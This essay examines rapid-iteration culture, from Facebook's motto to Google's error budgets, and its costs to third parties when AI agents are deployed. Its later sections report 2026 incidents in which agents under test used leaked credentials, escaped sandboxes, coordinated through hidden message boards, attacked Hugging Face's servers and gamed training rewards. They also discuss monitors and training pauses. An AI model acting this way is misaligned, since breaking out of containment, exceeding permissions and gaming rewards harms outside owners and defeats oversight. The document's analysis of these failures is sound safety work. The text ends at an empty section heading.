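# "Move Fast and Break Things" in AI Deployment and Its Costs to Third-Party Infrastructure

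## Rapid iteration and the costs it can place on others

"Move fast and break things" was a motto of Facebook, the company now called Meta. The phrase came to stand for rapid iteration, a common practice in the internet industry in which engineers release a small change early, watch what goes wrong and repair it afterwards. On an ordinary website, a mistake usually means that a page fails to load for a while. Companies now apply the same practice to AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can run commands, browse, log in or send messages without a person approving each step. An agent's mistakes can happen on a computer that belongs to somebody else, and the owner may have to deal with the consequences.

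Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to collect the opening hours of every museum in a region. The agent requests the same pages from one small museum's website many thousands of times in a night, and the site goes down. The museum pays its hosting firm an extra $300, and a volunteer spends a Saturday getting the site running again. The firm that trained the AI model is the developer, and the travel company is the deployer. The museum is a third party because the agent affects it even though it didn't build, deploy or use the agent. Its website is third-party infrastructure, a term that also covers other people's servers, networks and accounts, and the registries from which programmers download shared code.

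The $300 and the lost Saturday are an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision. They don't appear in the travel company's accounts. If a law, a contract or a bill from the museum made the company pay, it would internalise the cost and have a reason to spend up to $300, plus the value of the Saturday, on making its agent slow down.

### The motto at Facebook

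The phrase was in circulation by 2009. Popik, in *Move fast and break things*, records a tweet from June of that year and an October interview in which the journalist Henry Blodget called it Mark Zuckerberg's "prime directive" to his developers. Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, explained it more fully in February 2012, in the letter to investors that accompanied the company's stock-market filing. Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, argued that companies slow down as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that a company that never broke anything was probably moving too slowly. The letter ties the motto to the practice of releasing small versions quickly and learning from them instead of trying to get everything right at once. Facebook had built a system that could test thousands of versions of the site at the same time.

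Fortune (2012) reported that the motto appeared on posters all over the company's campus, next to "Done is better than perfect". It also described engineers who stayed up all night to mock up new features and managers who were willing to scrap even the profile page for something better.

Accounts differ on what the slogan asked of Facebook's engineers. Andrew Bosworth, a long-serving Facebook executive, wrote in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* that people often misunderstood it. He compares the company to a hiker who reaches the top of a hill, sees higher mountains and must descend to reach them. Facebook took such a risk when it opened its network for college students to everybody, because it could have lost the students. On this reading, the slogan meant disrupting a comfortable product, which need not lower quality. Zuckerberg's own explanation in 2014 was that speed mattered so much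 that the company would tolerate a few bugs. Bosworth's version is more flattering, and he wrote it after Facebook had retired the slogan. But in both versions Facebook risks its own product, and the people who decide to take the risk bear the loss if it fails.

Zuckerberg publicly dropped the motto on 30 April 2014 at F8, Facebook's conference for outside software developers. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he told them that breaking things had stopped making Facebook faster, because engineers lost more time fixing bugs than they had saved by rushing. The new motto was "move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). He conceded that it was less catchy and, as quoted by Business Insider, that it might mean moving "a little bit slower upfront". Facebook also promised to support its core interfaces, which other firms' apps used to let people log in or share, for at least two years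 after any change. It would number the versions so that app makers could choose which one to build on, and fix major bugs within 48 hours.

Those promises responded to complaints from app makers outside the company. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over* recounts that, before 2014, they often protested that Facebook's updates broke their products. Facebook had a commercial reason to care, since it wanted those firms to keep building on its platform and they could take their work elsewhere. The museum in the example has nothing similar to withhold from the travel company.

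### From a small change to a full release

The motto went, and the method became faster and more orderly. In 2017 Facebook published an account of how a change reaches its website:

1. An engineer writes a small change. Automated tests run on it, and if it passes, it joins the main copy of the code.
2. The new version goes to Facebook's own employees. Alerts block the release if something that used to work has stopped working, and an emergency button lets staff halt it.
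3. The version goes to 2% of live traffic, where engineers look for odd cases that neither the tests nor the employees brought up.
4. If nothing looks wrong, it goes to everyone. A further tool gathers users' reports and alerts engineers to anomalies.

Many new features also sit behind a switch in a system called Gatekeeper. If a feature causes problems, an engineer can turn it off without changing the rest of the release.

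Facebook introduced this system in stages, the same way the system releases code. It tried the new process on half its employees, then on 0.1%, 1% and 10% of live traffic, and extended it to all traffic only after about a year. The older process, which released the site three times a day, had begun to struggle with the volume of changes. By 2016 engineers were adding more than 1,000 changes a day, and one weekly release could contain 10,000. Smaller batches make it easier to find the change that caused a problem.

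In *Scaling Releases*, Kotovs and McGinty describe the same system in 2024, when it made about ten releases a day and a finished change took an average of 4.5 hours to reach the public. A small share of users gets the new version first, while the rest keep the old one. If the two groups' traffic differs by much, the release pauses and the engineers responsible for that measurement get a message. Meta does not pause for every fault. Kotovs and McGinty explain that doing so would delay other urgent fixes, and that a release has to be good enough for the few hours until the next one. This policy still reflects the old motto, since Meta knowingly releases some faults because it expects to replace them within hours.

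Facebook's engineers gave "we own the entire stack" as one reason for their success. They controlled the servers, the code and the release tools. On mobile phones, where they depended on other companies' tools, they gradually moved from a release every four weeks to one a week but no faster, while the website changed several times a day.

### What an error budget counts

How much breakage should a company accept? Google's engineers turned the question into arithmetic. In Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping services running, they begin by choosing a target for availability, the share of time or of requests for which the service works. Whatever the target leaves over is the error budget. For a target of 99.9% over 30 days:

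30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes

43,200 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes of permitted failure

Google's *Availability Table* has the same figure for a month. Google usually measures availability by requests rather than time, because a service with servers around the world is nearly always working somewhere. A service with the same target that receives a million requests in four weeks can fail 1,000 of them and still meet it.

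Developers may keep releasing changes until they have used up the error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) then halts all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, which is a little over eight minutes for a 99.9% target, the team must write up what went wrong and fix the underlying cause.

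A bad version uses less of the budget if it is released gradually. One that fails for every user for 20 minutes uses 46% of the month's 43.2 minutes. If it reaches only 2% of users in those 20 minutes before someone stops it, it uses the equivalent of 0.4 minutes, or less than 1%. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* therefore recommends phased releases and experiments on 1% of users as ways to launch more within the same budget.

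Companies tend to judge product developers by how quickly they ship and reliability engineers by how rarely the service fails, so developers can cause outages that the reliability engineers have to fix. The error budget counts those outages against the developers' next launch. Google reports that developers ask for more testing when the budget is nearly gone, but that this works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch. In the terms of the museum example, Google has internalised a cost, though only between two departments of one firm.

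The calculation leaves out losses outside the company. In Google's worked example, improving a service from 99.9% to 99.99% availability is worth $900, which is 0.09% of the service's $1 million revenue. If the improvement costs more than that, it is not worth making. Customers can get their own losses included by contract. Google describes agreements with business customers of its office software that carry penalties if it misses its target. The museum has no such contract, and the travel company's agent could keep the museum's site down for ten hours without using any of the 43.2 minutes of downtime the travel company allows its own service.

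Google designed the error budget to manage its own services, and it does that well. But a company can stay within its error budget while its agents cause harm elsewhere.

### Why release early at all

Real use exposes faults that tests miss, and Facebook's 2% stage exists to find them. For example, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) describes a bug on the website of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that deleted the first few words of anyone who began typing before the page had finished loading. Every paying customer could run into it, and apparently nobody at Anthropic had noticed. Orosz complained in public, and three days later the bug was gone. He found the lapse embarrassing but thought Anthropic's haste made business sense. It had built Claude Cowork, a product that handles office documents, in ten days, and Microsoft needed two to three months to launch a competing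 product.

Releasing changes more slowly has drawbacks too, including for reliability. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, but Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing new features during a release freeze, the unreleased work piles up, and a run of broken releases almost inevitably follows when the freeze ends. In *Embracing Risk*, Google also estimates that one further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before, though a customer whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell 99.99% reliability from 99.999%.

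Speed does not have to ruin quality either. Stumm, in *Publications*, summarises a 2016 study of continuous deployment, the practice of releasing changes as soon as they are ready, in which the engineering team grew twentyfold and the code fiftyfold without harm to productivity or software quality. In Facebook's figures for its mobile apps from 2012 to 2016, the number of critical problems also stayed nearly constant however often the company released new versions. Both results should be treated with some caution because they come from people describing a system they worked with, but the pattern is plausible and the later account from Meta does not contradict it.

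The case for rapid iteration is strong, and I think most engineers would accept it for a website. Its weakness is that all of the evidence concerns faults in the company's own product. Learning from real use means learning from damage to whoever is there when a fault appears. The company learns from the fault in every case, but whether it also bears the damage depends on where the fault appears.

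### When breaking things is cheap

An xkcd comic reproduced by Popik gives the motto to a character and lists the jobs that character has lost, including surgeon, crane operator and air traffic controller. As the joke implies, the harm from breaking things depends on the work. Breaking things does little harm when four conditions hold: the company can undo the failure, the company can see it, the failure stays within the company's own systems, and the people it affects have agreed to the risk. A website like Facebook's comes close to meeting all four conditions, but an AI agent working on someone else's server may meet none of them.

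A Facebook engineer can remove a faulty feature by turning off a switch, but some failures cannot be undone this way, even on a company's own service. Google's handbook distinguishes profile pictures that fail to load from a fault that shows one user's private contacts to another. In the second case, Google would consider shutting down the whole service while it investigates. An agent on an outside server can cause either kind of failure. Its deployer can stop it within seconds, but that does not restore a deleted file or make a copied password secret again. The server's owner has to restore the file from a backup, if there is one, and change the passwords. The deployer often cannot help with the repair because it has no right to log in.

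The failure is also harder to detect. Meta's engineers find faults by comparing groups of users on their own site. A deployer whose agent is working elsewhere has a log of the agent's commands and the replies it received, but that log doesn't show the museum's visitors getting an error page. The museum's staff can see a flood of requests but may not know whose agent sent them. Neither side has the full story until one finds the other, and if nobody complains, the deployer may reasonably conclude that all went well. Rapid iteration depends on feedback, so unreported failures don't get corrected.

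Gradual release limits the damage from a faulty web page more reliably than the damage from an AI agent. If 2% of users see a new page, each meets roughly the same small fault. But one agent with an internet connection and a valid password can wreck a system that thousands of people depend on, even if it is the only copy running. Software engineers call the amount that a single change can damage its "blast radius", and an agent's blast radius depends on what it can reach. Developers try to limit that reach with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, showed that tests can still affect outside systems.

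Consent was always the weakest of the four. Facebook's employees used the first version as part of their jobs, and about a million Android users had joined its programme for trying out unfinished versions. Nobody asked the ordinary users in the 2%, but they had chosen the service and could leave it, whereas the museum had made no such choice. Anybody who puts a website on the public internet can arguably expect automated visitors, since search engines have visited websites for decades. That justifies an agent that reads a few pages at a modest rate, but not traffic that takes the site down, and still less an agent that gets in with somebody else's password.

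So an agent can fall short of these conditions by a little or by a lot. A public forum's staff can see a mistaken comment and quickly delete it. Deleting a database that has no backup is at the other extreme. In both cases, the person who makes the repairs had no part in the decision to run the agent.

### The Amazon outages of 2026

Amazon's retail website failed several times within a week in early March 2026. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a six-hour outage that kept millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. For a site with a 99.9% uptime target, six hours of complete failure would use up more than eight months of allowed downtime. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million errors on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout.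 It reports a further 6.3 million lost orders on 5 March.

How much of this came from AI is in dispute. In a report that Orosz quotes, the Financial Times said it had seen a briefing note for an internal meeting that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed by Fortune (2026), someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It added that AI-written code caused none of the outages.

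Headlines that blamed AI coding tools for millions of lost orders went further than the evidence. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, connects at least one disruption to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. But the outage of 5 March seems to have been caused by a change to the site's settings that a single operator could make without formal approval or any automatic check, according to openclawai-io.pages.dev, which gives a second-hand account of internal documents. If that is right, about 98% of the reported lost orders came from an outage with no known link to AI, and the AI-related incident is more likely to be the much smaller one of 2 March.

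Who bears the harm from a failure depends less on its cause than on where it happens. These failures happened in Amazon's own store, where staff could see them at once in the order count and had the access to fix them. Customers had not agreed to an outage, but they could buy elsewhere, and Amazon's figures showed each one who did as a lost sale. Independent merchants who sell through the site presumably lost business too, but they at least have a contract with Amazon, which has reason to keep them.

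Amazon then tightened its rules. The Safety Mag reports a 90-day period of stricter review, in which engineers on the affected systems need extra approvals, must document their changes and have to pass automated reliability checks. Briefly's summary calls this deliberate slowing of code changes "controlled friction". The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts of the review period could be true if the extra approvals apply to critical changes in general, whether or not AI was used. Amazon had reason to act because it had lost orders itself, which is roughly what economists' models of care would predict for a firm that bears its own losses.

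An earlier incident is closer to the museum's situation. In mid-December 2025, according to Financial Times reporting quoted by Orosz, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a system. The agent deleted the system's whole environment to rebuild it, and for 13 hours customers could not use a tool for calculating their costs. Amazon said, according to GeekWire, that a person had set the access permissions wrongly, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the disruption. Orosz, too, holds the engineer who gave the agent such broad permissions responsible.

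Even by Amazon's account, an agent with too much access destroyed a working system. The damage stayed small because the agent's deployer also owned the system, knew how to rebuild it and had the right to do so. If the environment had belonged to the museum, the museum would have had to deal with the 13-hour disruption and rebuild the system, and Amazon would not have had lost orders to learn from.

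Amazon has since adjusted what it asks of its engineers, without giving up on speed. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline for the job that puts the outcome of the work above the choice of tools. A week later, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that a team inside Amazon Web Services took less than a week to turn an idea for an open-source AI model into something the public could use.

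## How AI companies test and release agents under time pressure

An AI agent reaches the public in about five stages: its developer trains the underlying model, evaluates it, lets employees use it, offers it to selected partners and releases it to everyone. Facebook released features in a similar order, first to employees, then to 2% of traffic, then to all users. But the first version of a Facebook feature could disrupt only Facebook, while a model may send requests to other people's computers even during training.

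### From training to general release

Agents learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks and a grading program rewards successful attempts. The task, the tools and the grader together make up an environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs these environments in sandboxes. The company switches off internet access for some tasks, but others require the model to browse the web or install software.

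This access affected outsiders as early as May 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a training run in which an agent needed a missing file, searched Hugging Face's website for it and tried to get it with a site user's leaked login token. Later that month, agents in another research run used leaked tokens to create a repository on the site. Even without a product release, these runs put Hugging Face's users at risk about two months before the better-known July intrusion.

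The developer's own researchers decide when training starts and whether it continues, and faulty training environments can delay it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company uses automated monitors to flag suspect environments and that a person then judges each flag. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had learned to game its rewards. For instance, it added excessive caveats to its answers to score well on honesty.

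In the next stage, evaluation, testers switch off safeguards that normally block dangerous actions so that they can find out the most a model can do. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. At this stage too, company staff decide whether a test continues. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network, and OpenAI reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop the evaluation. Two weeks later, agents under test broke into Hugging Face.

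Outside organisations also run evaluations, often on their own systems and with reduced safeguards. After Claude models entered real systems from a third party's misconfigured test environment, Anthropic asked its testers to follow stricter rules. Testers should cut off internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation and confirm that each task has a solution. They should also monitor the model continuously and end any run that goes beyond its permitted targets. Until such rules work reliably, a test could affect anyone with a computer on the internet, even if they know nothing about it.

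A test result can delay the whole project. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of cyber capability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra, and slowed the work down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

Employees then begin to use the model in their own work. The company still controls who has access and can withdraw it quickly. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew access to a model designed to work alone for long periods after limited internal use revealed behaviour that its tests had missed. It built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and then restored limited access. An employee's agent with an internet connection can reach outside websites, so weak protections anywhere in the company can put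 those sites at risk. At the end of August, Anthropic was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

In a limited preview, the developer gives chosen partners early access to a model, and some of them get fewer safeguards because they do defensive security work. For example, partners used Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards while Anthropic was still writing the safety practices it wanted them to follow. Unlike the partners, the owners of the websites and servers that these agents might reach had not agreed to take part.

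Senior staff decide on general release, but their researchers can delay it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

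The public version tends to have the most protection. In OpenAI's runs of ExploitGym, ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Outsiders can therefore encounter an agent's least restrained version first, the reverse of Facebook's order. General release adds a different risk because far more people then run agents, for purposes the developer did not choose.

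### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, starting with weaker models or a few users, and learning from each step before taking the next. Schools, employers and governments also get time to adapt to a modest system before a much stronger one arrives. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument for slowing down. He said the company might have to pace development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

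The model whose access OpenAI withdrew is good evidence for the approach. A test written for short tasks may miss what a model does after many hours of work, and OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A company that waited for perfect tests would therefore never release a model. If a company released nothing until its final system was ready, everyone would also encounter that system at once.

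Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised a company post about its cautious release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Brundage worried that the post put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns, because it seemed to favour releasing models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. If so, uncertainty counts in favour of release, although gradual release is meant to reduce uncertainty.

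OpenAI's version of the argument for iterative deployment assumes that the company watches early use closely, has safeguards that step in when something goes wrong, and can halt or reverse a release. The July evaluations did not meet these conditions. OpenAI had monitors that check a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the tests. The intrusion does not refute iterative deployment, but it weakens the assumption that the early steps are the safe ones.

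### Rivals and China

A simpler reason companies move quickly is that their competitors do. Suppose two AI companies would both prefer to slow down together. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rival's better model, and it can win customers by continuing if its rival slows down. Each therefore has a commercial reason to continue whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in July 2026.

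*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars each. Yet more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI's Sam Altman also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), though Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach.

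Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and that some forms of coordination between them would need government support to be lawful. He also thinks a careful company can start a "race to the top", because good practices attract staff and customers and competitors then copy them. However, Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company has more influence when it leads but also speeds up the whole field by leading.

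*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed with Amodei about the race but doubted that its leader should set the pace. At the time, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, profitable and preparing to sell shares. That does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but a promise from a company in this position is more credible if outsiders can check it.

Competition with China makes a full stop to AI development harder to defend. Amodei rejects one partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. President Trump went further in September, saying that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, instead recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown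 with China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If the talks fail and China races ahead anyway, Lifland thinks the US should resume, but as slowly as it can without losing.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than America's lead, so no purely American slowdown could be enough.

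Competition with China gives companies little reason to skip ordinary precautions. Amodei estimates that the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a twelve-month one, which matters. Checking that a test computer has no connection to the internet takes far less time, and a rival abroad would probably gain little from the delay.

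### What slowing down has cost

Between August and November 2026, the two companies disclosed several pauses. The April freeze came to light only when Anthropic described it in August.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold afterwards |
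| 31 August | Anthropic | Changes to its main training environments, in April | About a month |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

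*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause OpenAI announced in August was its first of this kind over safety. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI said the new security measures came at "great cost" but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and the value of the delayed research.

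Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run a model) that it covers, though the figure varies by task, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If a company monitored half of its inference, its total inference bill would rise by 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for it. This is a modest case of internalising a cost, because the company is paying for a precaution that partly protects third parties.

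OpenAI also accepted that responders must pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued while staff were still working out what the alert meant.

OpenAI paused training in September within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a separate event on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged.

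Anthropic postponed products and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. Much of this began in April, before the July incidents. For a while, the company's public position was less cautious than its actions. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, and less than two weeks later the company revealed that it had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* recalls the company's earlier argument that advancing capabilities required no immediate pause as long as it followed its safety rules. The statements can be reconciled, since a company can pause a few risky environments without slowing down as a whole, but outsiders had no way of knowing that at the time.

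Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

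Lifland was less impressed by the delay's effect. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that it sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. If it did so throughout the period in which AI comes to automate AI research, the group's model predicts that full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later.

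These estimates come from modelling a process that nobody has yet observed, so the exact number of days is not very reliable. They also cover only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its behaviour. The delay could be worthwhile for those reasons even if it barely changed when dangerous AI arrives.

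### Staff who left

Siddiqui noted that by September, resignations and warnings from former researchers had added to the pressure on OpenAI. That month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

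David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026).

The pauses give OpenAI's reply some support, since the company did stop valuable work twice, but both times it acted after its agents had misbehaved. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the August slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify. He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Former employees know how a company makes decisions, which gives their criticism weight, but we cannot tell from a general complaint about culture whether a particular failure came from haste.

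### Did speed cause the failures?

The best evidence that speed caused a failure of quality control comes from Anthropic. The company admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. People had to judge the flagged ones, and faults accumulated faster than they could fix them. When Anthropic froze changes in April and examined the environments properly, it flagged more than 10% of those in its main training mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating.

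It is less certain whether that failure led to intrusions. To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model would break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' infrastructure. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This comparison is quite convincing evidence that bad environments can cause dangerous behaviour. But the experiment used only faulty environments, which were a minority in ordinary training. Anthropic only hypothesises that such faults contributed to its July incidents.

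The evidence that OpenAI rushed is more circumstantial. It took its compromised software service offline on 5 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Two days looks hasty for such a repair. But OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the response had not realized that agents were leaving messages for one another, so they might have restarted the tests even if they had waited two weeks.

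An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, about six weeks before the July tests. That was enough time to act on the warning had it reached the right people. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when to report a concern and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests that poor communication was at least as much of a problem as a shortage of time.

Other failures have not been shown to result from time pressure. Somebody left a connection open in the environment where Claude was being tested, a mistake people also make in slow organisations. A rushed schedule may have made it more likely, but no published evidence shows that it did. The planned share sales and the rivalry between the companies may also have contributed, but there is no published evidence of that either. Both could give a company a reason to cut a check short, but showing that it did so would require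 knowing which check it skipped and why.

A slower schedule would have fixed some faults only if someone had used the extra time to look for them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board during the intrusion. The agents kept trying because the test gave them no good way to stop. Anthropic's rule that testers should first confirm that a task has a solution directly addresses this problem, and OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

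## How AI agents under test broke into outside systems in 2026

During tests in 2026, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. The testers did not intend this, and some of the computers' owners did not know about it until the model's developer told them.

Most of the tests were versions of an exercise called capture the flag. A tester hides a piece of text, the flag, on a computer in a made-up network, and the model has to break in and fetch it. Because the model is following an instruction to attack, usually with its safeguards switched off, the exercise is safe only if everything it can reach is fake.

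### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a way to finish the task and tried to attack an internal service that supplied agents with software. The attack failed, but within days other agents were leaving each other messages on the same service. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with agents using the internet where the rules forbade it. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

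On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the service. An alert the next day led staff to the test, where they found the agents exchanging messages. The staff on call then advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have reached that view because OpenAI had asked its models to attack computers, and the models appeared to be attacking only OpenAI's own.

The agents kept control for another week. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the service and caused an outage, which prompted a fuller investigation than the first alert had. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and altered settings, and they took the service offline. By the end of 6 July, they had withdrawn a password that many agents shared, closed the weak points they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

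OpenAI found the fault, fixed it and carried on, as a website team would. This usually works for a website because a bug does not adapt to the fix. But OpenAI's agents looked for a way around it, and by 8 July they were back on the internet. Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the July intrusion, which began in later runs and depended on a different flaw. Pausing all such tests until somebody understood why the agents were cooperating might have prevented it.

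### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. They collected login details that some of its users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they ran their first commands on one of the production servers that serve its users. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also taken credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, and copied private data, including a large file from one user's account.

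Nobody at OpenAI intervened in the attack, which tailed off after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from the nonprofit evaluator METR, could not establish why so many runs ended at once. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Hugging Face itself found the intrusion, with help from an AI system that sorts its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. By then the company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

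For its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers instead. OpenAI had switched off filters of this kind for the agents that carried out the attack.

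OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intrusion had exposed its data. Two days later, an unrelated alert about agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure set off a new investigation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, so the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI's notice came nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face had told the public.

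### Who else the agents reached

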